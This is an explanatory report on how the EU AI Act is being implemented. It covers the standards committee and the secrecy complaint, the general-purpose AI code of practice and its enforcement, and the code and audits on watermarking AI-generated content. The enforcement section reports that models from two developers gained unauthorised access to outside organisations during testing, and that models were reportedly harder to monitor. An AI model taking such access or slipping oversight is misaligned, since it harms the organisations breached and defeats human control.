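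The Commission requested standards in ten areas. The table matches these areas with the main standards the committee planned, and gives the standards' status on 21 October 2026 from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

| Requested area | Planned standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | AI risk management | In development |
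| Data quality and governance | Separate standards on datasets and bias | In development |
| Logging | AI trustworthiness framework | In development |
| Transparency for users | AI trustworthiness framework | In development |
| Human oversight | AI trustworthiness framework | In development |
| Accuracy | AI trustworthiness framework, with a separate standard on computer vision | In development |
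| Robustness | AI trustworthiness framework | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment framework | In development |

Standards "in development" can include drafts already out for public comment, but the timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, another draft would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the rules for standalone systems apply, and companies would then have no time to adapt. Skipping the formal vote would save some months. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably need to extend or replace it.

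For general-purpose AI models, the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026 and relied on a voluntary code of practice instead.

### Who writes the standards

Smith counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries on JTC 21 and calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the field has seen. In a presentation a few months earlier, the secretariat mentioned organisations from more than 20 countries.

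It is much harder to find out whom these people work for. The committee's internal website lists its members and the national body that appointed each one, but not their employers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts.

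That figure is weak evidence against industry dominance, because "independent" experts can include consultants whose clients sell AI. If 45 of 100 experts work for companies and ten "independent" experts consult for AI companies, a majority has ties to industry. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, since companies can usually afford to give their experts more time for the work.

Several groups outside industry take an active part in developing the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness and helps produce a public newsletter. ANEC has experts in every working group, and the children's rights organisation 5Rights is also active. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows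 the work.

EU grants help to pay for this. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000 for all their standards work. The Commission reports that such organisations still struggle with how long the work takes, what it costs and how the standards bodies are run. They also find it a disadvantage that so much of the process happens in separate national committees. The national standards bodies hold the votes, so an organisation with good arguments in Brussels may still need allies in many countries.

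### The complaint about secrecy

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying power, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the Commission was letting private bodies secretly write rules with legal force. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents.

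The complaint drew on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it held that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. Neither ruling settled whether people may also see the minutes and the list of participants. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called these issues significant because the standards could affect fundamental rights.

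The Commission had replied that a draft has no legal effect until citation, so the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to drafts. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The Commission rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

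The last argument is a good reason not to bar companies from the committee, but it doesn't justify hiding their names. A rule could let Google's engineers help write a standard and still require the committee to disclose their employer. The argument about legal effect is a sound reading of the ruling, but the committee makes the important choices, such as an acceptable error rate, during drafting, when outsiders have the least information.

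CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the European Commission attached. They confirmed that working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and pointed to the public enquiry as the stage open to everyone. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing, without consent, who another participant is or whom that person represents when they use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes.

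The enquiry is an effective safeguard when JTC 21 has to address the comments before publication. The October 2025 measures weakened it by allowing the committee to defer comments to the next version.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also made several suggestions for more openness, which she publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission can only encourage private standards bodies to go further than EU law requires.

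### Why the standards are late

The first deadline was probably unrealistic because it gave the committee 23 months to cover ten areas, while ISO and IEC allow 36 months for a single project before they cancel it. The formal vote on EN 18286 closed almost 37 months after the request, which is roughly normal for an international standard. The other standards are now late even by that measure, so the short deadline explains only part of the delay.

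Drafting took most of the time. For EN 18286, 29 of the 41 months between request and citation had passed before the draft was ready for public comment. Skipping the formal vote therefore shortens the stage after drafting, which was already the shorter one. The small drafting group is meant to speed up drafting itself, though it saves some of that time by consulting other experts less.

The most convincing reason that drafting took so long is that AI is a new field. In an earlier article, Smith wrote that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art. The request makes this harder by defining state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. For many AI risks, the committee had to write down good practice before any existed. But standards for long-established products can also be delayed. Smith also notes that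 the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for more than ten years.

The scope of the work added to the delay, because the standards must fit together and suit very different products. Inexperience also contributed. The secretariat reported that many of the new experts had never drafted a standard, and that building consensus among so many interests took time. It had reason to avoid blaming any committee member, but the Commission's review in February 2025 supports its point about inexperience. Officials found problems with how the drafts fitted together, as one would expect if separate groups of newcomers had written them.

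The role of commercial conflict is the hardest to judge. Companies that sell high-risk systems have gained at least a year from the postponement, and some of them may sit on the committee. This doesn't show that anyone stalled, because before the Commission proposed the postponement, a company that held up the standards risked having to comply without them. The order in which the standards appeared doesn't settle the question either. The bargaining models would predict early agreement on a quality management standard because it threatens few products, but it is also the least novel of the ten, since companies in other industries have used such systems for decades.

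Nobody outside JTC 21 can separate the effects of conflict from those of technical difficulty on the committee's work, the way Simcoe did for internet standards. The Commission says it must refuse access to the committee's minutes and has no record of who employs the experts.

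## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, took effect in August 2025, before any standards committee had written the details. The Act fills the gap with a code of practice, which stakeholders helped draft and companies may sign to show how they comply. Under Article 53, every provider must document its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

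### What a signature is worth

Article 56 required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have a code ready by 2 May 2025. The office could invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and others could support the work. The article does not require them to agree. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would then assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission could issue common rules instead if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025 (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

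This fallback was optional, like the Commission's power to replace a missing standard for high-risk AI. But the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 with or without a code, so a company could not escape them by obstructing the drafting, just as it could not under the American wiretapping law.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and that the AI Office will focus on whether they follow it. Other companies must show compliance in another way, for example by comparing their measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

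Signing the code still gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the code brings no presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof does not shift to the authority. Even if a signatory runs every test in the code, the AI Office can decide that Article 55 required more, and the company then has to defend its choices. The difference may matter little while the AI Office checks only adherence to the code, but it would matter in court.

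### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined an online plenary that September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the participants then split into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, led the groups and wrote the code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

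The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with two weeks for written comments. The chairs received 354 submissions and published a second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the comment period closed. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet had time to address them. A third draft followed in March 2025, and the final version on 10 July, 69 days after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties began. By then, according to the European Commission, the process had involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

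Participants could speak at meetings, answer polls and send comments, but they had no vote on the text. Unlike the chair of an ISO committee, the chairs did not have to establish consensus. The code was the chairs' judgement after a large consultation, and the Commission and the member states then approved it. That description is more accurate than "co-designed by AI stakeholders", which is what Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the code in a statement quoted by the privacy association IAPP.

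A clear advantage of the arrangement was that nobody could delay the text by refusing to agree. The chairs finished in just over nine months, while the first harmonised standard under the Act took more than four times as long. Like the neutral party in Farrell and Simcoe's model, the chairs could end an argument, but unlike that party, they knew the subject.

Developers, however, had leverage that participants such as charities and novelists lacked, because a voluntary code is worth little if the leading companies refuse to sign it. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs at each stage. The Commission explained that they were the code's main addressees, and the chairs did need to know what was feasible. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained about secrecy in the standards committee, called this privileged access. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a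 paper for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that working group experts noticed a lack of openness from about the time of the third draft. They also say that many of the significant concessions came in the last few months, when outsiders could see least.

### Outside testing, from draft to draft

The chairs explained some of their changes in the drafts, so readers can follow a dispute over whether independent experts should test a model before its release.

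The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have signatories "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The chairs left open when such testing was appropriate and who was qualified to do it. Signatories would also send the AI Office a safety report before releasing a model.

In the second draft, the chairs recorded objections from both sides. Providers thought outside testing was too immature for strict rules and feared that it would become a licensing requirement for release, while other participants wanted sufficient testing to be mandatory. The chairs limited the duty to specified cases and required evaluators to have expertise in the risk, technical skill, information security and independence. A company that found no qualified evaluator after a good-faith search could rely on its own assessment. It could also reject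 an evaluator's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report.

The chairs changed the deadline for the safety report for the same reason. Providers worried that sending it in advance implied that they needed approval, so the chairs made it due by the time of release and encouraged them to send it two weeks earlier.

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft objected to giving evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request, which it said went far beyond current practice. It preferred approaches used after a model's release, such as outside research and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws). *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, records that the paper went to Germany's economy ministry in February 2025. Companies could therefore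 argue for changes through national governments as well as in the workshops.

The last row of the table draws on Torchio and Goodger and on the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

| Version | Outside testing before release | Safety report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" testing, with cases and evaluators undefined | Before release |
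| Second draft, December 2024 | In specified cases, unless the company finds no qualified evaluator | By release; two weeks earlier encouraged |
| Final code, July 2025 | Required, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or reasonable efforts find no evaluator | At release |

The final rule still requires outside testing, and it is arguably firmer than the first draft because a company must now have its model tested unless it qualifies for one of two exceptions. Evaluators must also have adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers did gain control over the release. The AI Office might not receive the full report until the day the model becomes public, and the company does not need anyone's permission to release it.

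The exceptions could still weaken the rule. A developer whose model passed an outside bioweapon test could train a successor, conclude from its own tests that the new model is just as safe, and then skip the outside test, which would have been the best check on that conclusion. Torchio and Goodger expect this to be uncommon, because companies have a commercial reason to make new models different from old ones.

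The chairs also dropped most of their measurable targets. The second draft had included performance indicators, such as giving evaluators access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the indicators, although Article 56 calls for them "as appropriate". An inspector can verify a 30-day limit more quickly than "adequate" access, which is open to dispute.

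### Opting out of AI training

The copyright chapter contains a smaller negotiated mandate. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rightsholders can opt out of this, except when the copying is for scientific research. For online works, they must opt out by machine-readable means, which the directive does not define. The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

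The usual tool is robots.txt, a short text file that a website publishes at a standard address. Each entry names a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. A newspaper can disallow a crawler that gathers training data and still allow one that collects pages for a search engine, if the two have different names. The file does not block access, so it works only with crawlers that follow it.

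The file also belongs to the website and not to the author. If 200 websites show a photographer's picture, the photographer can edit the file on perhaps one of them. A reservation embedded in the picture would travel with it, but many websites remove such metadata, as the American cases against Polyvore and Shutterstock showed.

From the first draft onwards, the code required signatories to use only crawlers that follow robots.txt. The first draft also called for "best efforts" to respect other widely used signals and for good-faith talks with rightsholders, convened and chaired by the Commission. The final chapter requires signatories to respect another machine-readable protocol if a standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed through talks at EU level.

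The first route leads mainly to the Internet Engineering Task Force, where Simcoe had found that commercial conflict slowed standards. In early 2025 it set up a working group called AI Preferences to write a common vocabulary for the uses a publisher allows or refuses, and a way to attach those choices to robots.txt or to the pages themselves. The group aimed to finish by August 2025 but was still arguing about the vocabulary at the end of that year. As with Do Not Track, agreeing on what the signal means is harder than sending it. Many publishers want to appear in search results but don't want an AI system to summarise their articles, while a search company may regard the summary as part of search.

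For the second route, the Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on which protocols to list as generally agreed. The design shares some of the weakness of section 512(i) in American copyright law. If a protocol needs the developers' agreement to qualify, they can avoid a further duty by never agreeing, and keep collecting unprotected works in the meantime. A developer cannot easily remove a work from a model already trained on it, so rightsholders lose something with each month of delay.

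But European developers are in a weaker position than American online services. The Commission decides what goes on the list, a standards organisation can act without it, and developers must respect reservations whether or not anyone agrees on a protocol. A rightsholder could argue that a developer broke the law by ignoring a clear machine-readable signal, even if that signal wasn't on any list.

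The chapter also became narrower. Under the first draft, signatories would have checked a supplier's copyright compliance before buying a dataset. As Torchio and Goodger complain, the final measures on reservations essentially cover only web-crawled material and leave out other sources, such as what users post on a company's own platform. But BSA (2025), the software companies' trade association, welcomed the final code's reference to the directive's "well-crafted and balanced" exception for text and data mining.

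### Who signed, and who objected

Kroet (2025) in Euronews reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which it keeps up to date, listed 21 companies in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the largest have stayed.

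Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission says the code adds no obligations. Kaplan had a point about external testing at least, since Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention external evaluators. External testing appears only in the Act's preamble, as an option alongside internal testing. A voluntary code can reasonably recommend the stronger option, but in doing so it goes beyond neutral guidance on the law.

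xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It has to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. No Chinese developer was on the first list, and none had joined by September 2026. Their absence matters because Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have released powerful models for anyone to download. The legal duties still apply to such companies if they offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office has to find out what they do without the help of a signed commitment.

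Industry associations kept up their criticism after the chairs made concessions. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve of them called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step". IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the computer industry association CCIA, which said the final version still imposed a disproportionate burden. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

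Critics on the other side won at least one change. The second and third drafts had split systemic risks into a main list and an optional one, which included some risks to fundamental rights. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that assessing these had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code dropped the two lists and requires companies to analyse whether other risks, such as those to mental health, are systemic. Companies do this analysis themselves, so the result depends on how closely the AI Office reads it.

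Civil society groups lost the section on whistleblowers. This probably matters less than it seems, because the section in the second draft mostly restated an EU directive that protects people who report breaches of the AI Act anyway. The groups mainly lost specific provisions, such as anonymous channels for employees worried about systemic risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office had no power to fine anyone under these rules. It promised to presume good faith from signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was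 adding 38 people to monitor companies.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

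The second set suggests weak compliance with the law itself, since the duty to publish a summary had already applied to new models for a year. It is weaker evidence about the code, which has only 22 full or partial signatories. At least nine of those companies, and probably many more, are not among them.

The code's most serious test so far came from two of its signatories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. According to Euronext, officials said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. The code is meant to encourage such cooperation, though a company that knew an incident would become public might have told the Commission anyway.

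The incidents also exposed a gap that Torchio and Goodger had identified in September 2025. Under the code, the full safety report is due when a model is released, but these models caused damage while their developers were still testing them. Torchio and Goodger wanted companies to send interim reports before release so that regulators would learn of new dangers in time.

In November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information at that point and had not publicly accused either company of breaking the Act.

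There is little independent evidence that the code's signatories do what they promised. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), for example, reports the company's own account of how its practices match the code. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office's new power to evaluate models makes this legally possible, but the office needs people who can do the work.

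Parts of the code are still open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offered a legal analysis and a checklist for only one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. Rightsholders and civil society groups could comment on every draft but do not have an equal place in the taskforce, so companies may have more influence over what "adequate" means in practice than they had over the decision to use that word.

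The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Each signatory can then decide whether to sign the new version. If the chairs of a revision added a requirement to report before releasing a model, some companies might refuse to sign, and the AI Office would have to choose between a stricter text with fewer signatures and the existing one. That choice will be easier if the AI Office has shown by then that it scrutinizes non-signatories more closely than signatories.

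## Marking AI-generated content: the agreed measures and audits of their use

Outsiders can see little of how companies implement the code for general-purpose models, but anyone with the right software can check whether an AI-generated picture is marked. Researchers have therefore been able to test marking measures on products that people use.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as the technology allows, and providers may consider cost, the state of the art and the limits of each kind of content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Hamit (2026) in *EU rules requiring labels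 on AI-generated content take effect*.

### Four words without numbers

An engineer cannot build a mark from those four words alone. A robust mark in a photograph might have to survive light compression, a screenshot or a deliberate attempt to remove it. A reliable detector needs limits on how many marked photographs it may miss and how many genuine ones it may wrongly flag, and tightening one limit usually means loosening the other.

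The aims can also conflict. Publishing a detector helps interoperability because anyone's software can then read the mark, but it also lets an attacker keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) defines each word but sets no numerical thresholds.

| Word | Definition in the code | What remains open |
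|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can obtain the detection result and understand it | How many people must understand it |
| Reliable | The detector accurately tells the system's output from other content | The acceptable error rates |
| Robust | Detection keeps working after ordinary processing and holds up against plausible attacks | How much processing, and how often it may fail |
| Interoperable | People can detect marks from different companies' systems | A common method for watermarks |

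### Three ways to mark content

The first candidate is signed metadata. The AI tool attaches a note to the file saying that AI made it, and adds a digital signature that anyone can check. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Checking is easy, because any compatible program can read the note. But the signature doesn't show that the content is true, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard leaves some parts of the file unprotected against changes. The measure also fails if someone takes a screenshot, which creates a new file without the note.

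A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself. In a picture, the AI tool slightly alters the pixels in a way that a matching detector can recognise. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice instead.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the key favours half the candidate words at each step and the model picks a favoured one 60% of the time. In 100 choices, ordinary text would contain about 50 favoured words, give or take 5, and watermarked text about 60. In 400 choices, ordinary text would contain about 200, give or take 10, and watermarked text about 240. Short texts are hard to check because the gap is much less clear in them.

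Rewriting or translating a text can remove its watermark, and so can running a picture through another AI model that redraws it. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, also treats forgery as a threat, because someone could add a watermark to content the AI system never produced. A forger could discredit a genuine photograph this way.

Providers can also keep logs of their output or store fingerprints, compact descriptions like those in YouTube's Content ID. Nobody can strip these from a file, because the provider holds them. But they require a large database, they can raise privacy problems, and heavy editing can prevent a match. False matches become more likely as the database grows. If the chance of a false match is one in ten million per comparison, a search through a million fingerprints will produce at least one false match about 10% of the time.

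*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested openly available versions of both methods on the same altered pictures. Even when a match from either method counted, only 69% of the copies were identified. The methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of pictures no longer matched their originals.

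### A detector and a million items

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, on two open models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector recognised 39% of marked texts that were 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and 56% to 59% of those with 400 tokens.

The table applies the 200-token result to a million texts. Each company's detector finds only that company's watermark, and only a small share of the texts in a mixed collection may carry it.

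| Marked texts in the million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 195,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 39,000 | 9,000 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 3,900 | 9,900 | 72% |

In the last row, a teacher who trusted the detector would accuse more innocent students than guilty ones. A stricter setting would reduce false alarms but miss more marked texts. Deployed systems may do better, because Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector, while the public software also includes a trained one.

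Image detectors can also raise false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the built-in detector of TrustMark, a family of open image watermarks, responded to between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked pictures, or 59,000 to 153,000 per million. They recommend checking for the specific code that a provider embeds, using a test designed to give at most one false match per million for each code. The test assumes that the bits in an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses, and *SynthID-Image* warns that they usually don't. Providers therefore need to measure the error rate on a very large number of real pictures.

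A negative result can also be wrong. According to *Watermarking* (2026), one text detector was calibrated on clean output to wrongly rule out the watermark in 10% of marked texts, but it did so in 80% to 99.8% of real-world marked texts. Google's public text detector can answer "uncertain", which is safer than always answering yes or no.

### What the code settled on

The Commission started work on the marking code on 5 November 2025, and *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice* (Liebermann, 2025) described a plan for two drafts and a final text within seven months. *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice* (CEPIS, 2026) reports that six independent experts led two working groups and wrote the code with input from stakeholders. One group dealt with marking by providers, and the other with visible labels on deepfakes and some published text.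 The Commission announced the final text on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duty began, in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026).

The experts finished on schedule, unlike the authors of the general-purpose code. They had an easier job, because most of the techniques already existed and they left the error rates open. They settled on the following combination:

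- Pictures, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF need both signed metadata and a hidden watermark.
- Plain text, which cannot carry metadata, needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt.
- Logs and fingerprints are optional, and are not enough by themselves.
- Providers must offer a detection tool free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run.
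- A provider can switch to another technique if it shows that the technique works at least as well.

The code requires watermarks in plain text longer than 200 tokens, although Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed six in ten marked texts of that length. The code acknowledges that such detection is less reliable and lets providers restrict it to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. This protects people from careless accusations, but an accused person may be unable to run the check. The Commission's July guidelines exclude source code from the duty, as the Polish report *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026) notes. This exclusion is sensible because Nemecek and colleagues found that detection on source code was barely better than chance.

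The experts postponed the hardest part of interoperability, which is working out which detector to use on a given piece of content. If 50 companies each ran their own detector at a tenth of a cent per check, testing a million pictures against all of them would cost $50,000. If each detector wrongly flagged one unmarked picture in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 49,000 of a million unmarked pictures would set off at least one detector. A public marker in the content that shows which detector to use would reduce the cost of checking a million pictures to $1,000. Signatories must adopt this or another remedy by 2 February 2027.

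Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their systems by their own methods. Nemecek and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify the results, because companies do not disclose their settings or release matching outputs with and without the watermark. Providers could easily supply both. Without this information, a regulator could confirm that a watermark exists but would struggle to tell whether it is as reliable as the provider reports.

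### Who signed, and when the duty began

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on marking. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that section, as did Meta, which had refused to sign the general-purpose code. The list did not include xAI, Midjourney or Runway.

Signatories can expect the focus to be on whether they adhere to the code, as under the general-purpose code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that do not sign must again show that their own methods comply, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains.

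Lawmakers gave systems on the market before 2 August four extra months. That period ended on 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

The duty has already changed products outside Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that, to comply with the Act, the company is adding watermarks to text from new models. It is adding them worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit them to Europe.

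### Audits of AI image generators

The best evidence from before the duty is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025). They chose 50 widely used image generators from search results, an app store and Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, such as Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They read the documentation and any available code, inspected the metadata, and ran the watermark and C2PA detectors they could find.

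The audit found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Eight of the ten systems from large developers that ran their own models had marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Only Google's Gemini had both metadata and a detectable watermark, the combination closest to what the code later required. Four systems always put a visible label on their pictures, and another five did so unless the user removed it or paid for a version without it.

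The study could have missed secret watermarks, because some companies do not release a detector. It also shows how easily marking can be lost when one company builds on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied watermarking software with some of their models, but many apps built on those models produced pictures without a detectable watermark. Requiring models themselves to mark content would help, but the code only encourages this because Article 50(2) applies to finished systems.

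A smaller test in September 2026 suggests that marking has become more common. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular tools, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable marks. Only the files from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway had both C2PA metadata and a watermark that the researchers could detect. Some of the other tools may have used watermarks that the researchers could not detect, and those already on the market in August had until December to comply. The ten tools were also better known than many of the 50 in the earlier study, so comparing the two results does not give a precise measure of the trend.

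### Marks that disappear after upload

Marking content helps most people only if the platform where they see it reads the mark and shows a label. In the same audit, the researchers uploaded their files to four platforms and recorded the labels after 24 hours. They also cite an earlier 2026 test of content from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which Mantzarlis conducted for the publication Indicator.

| Platform | Labelled in the September 2026 audit | Labelled in the earlier test |
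|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 | Not tested |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | About half |

Overall, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Different files and a single test account make the improvement uncertain. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the OpenAI files, even though these carried C2PA metadata, which both platforms say they use for detection.

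When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could read, which include Google's SynthID watermark. This result supports the code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata.

Tests on pictures already in circulation are harder to interpret than tests on files that researchers made and uploaded themselves, because the researchers don't know which marks each picture had at the start. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found SynthID in 36 of 200 pictures that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X. The earliest of the 36 appeared on 25 April 2026. The other 164 may date from before OpenAI used the watermark, or may have lost it through editing.

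For their 2026 audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among 400 posts found with keywords such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate in similar posts could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes. They also cannot tell whether each unlabelled deepfake came from a tool that added no mark, had its mark removed, or carried a mark that the platform ignored.

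The code does little to close this gap between generator and viewer. It requires AI providers to preserve existing metadata when their systems process a file, but only encourages signatories that run platforms to do the same, even though providers depend on platforms to keep the marks they add. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists deepfake labels as one way for large platforms to reduce risks but does not require them.

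### China's state standard

China gave platforms a larger role. Its internet regulator and three other government bodies issued labelling measures in March 2025, and these took effect that September together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Providers must put a notice in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, add a visible or audible label. Platforms must check the metadata and label posts that contain the notice. If they find no notice but detect signs of AI, they must label the content as suspected AI.

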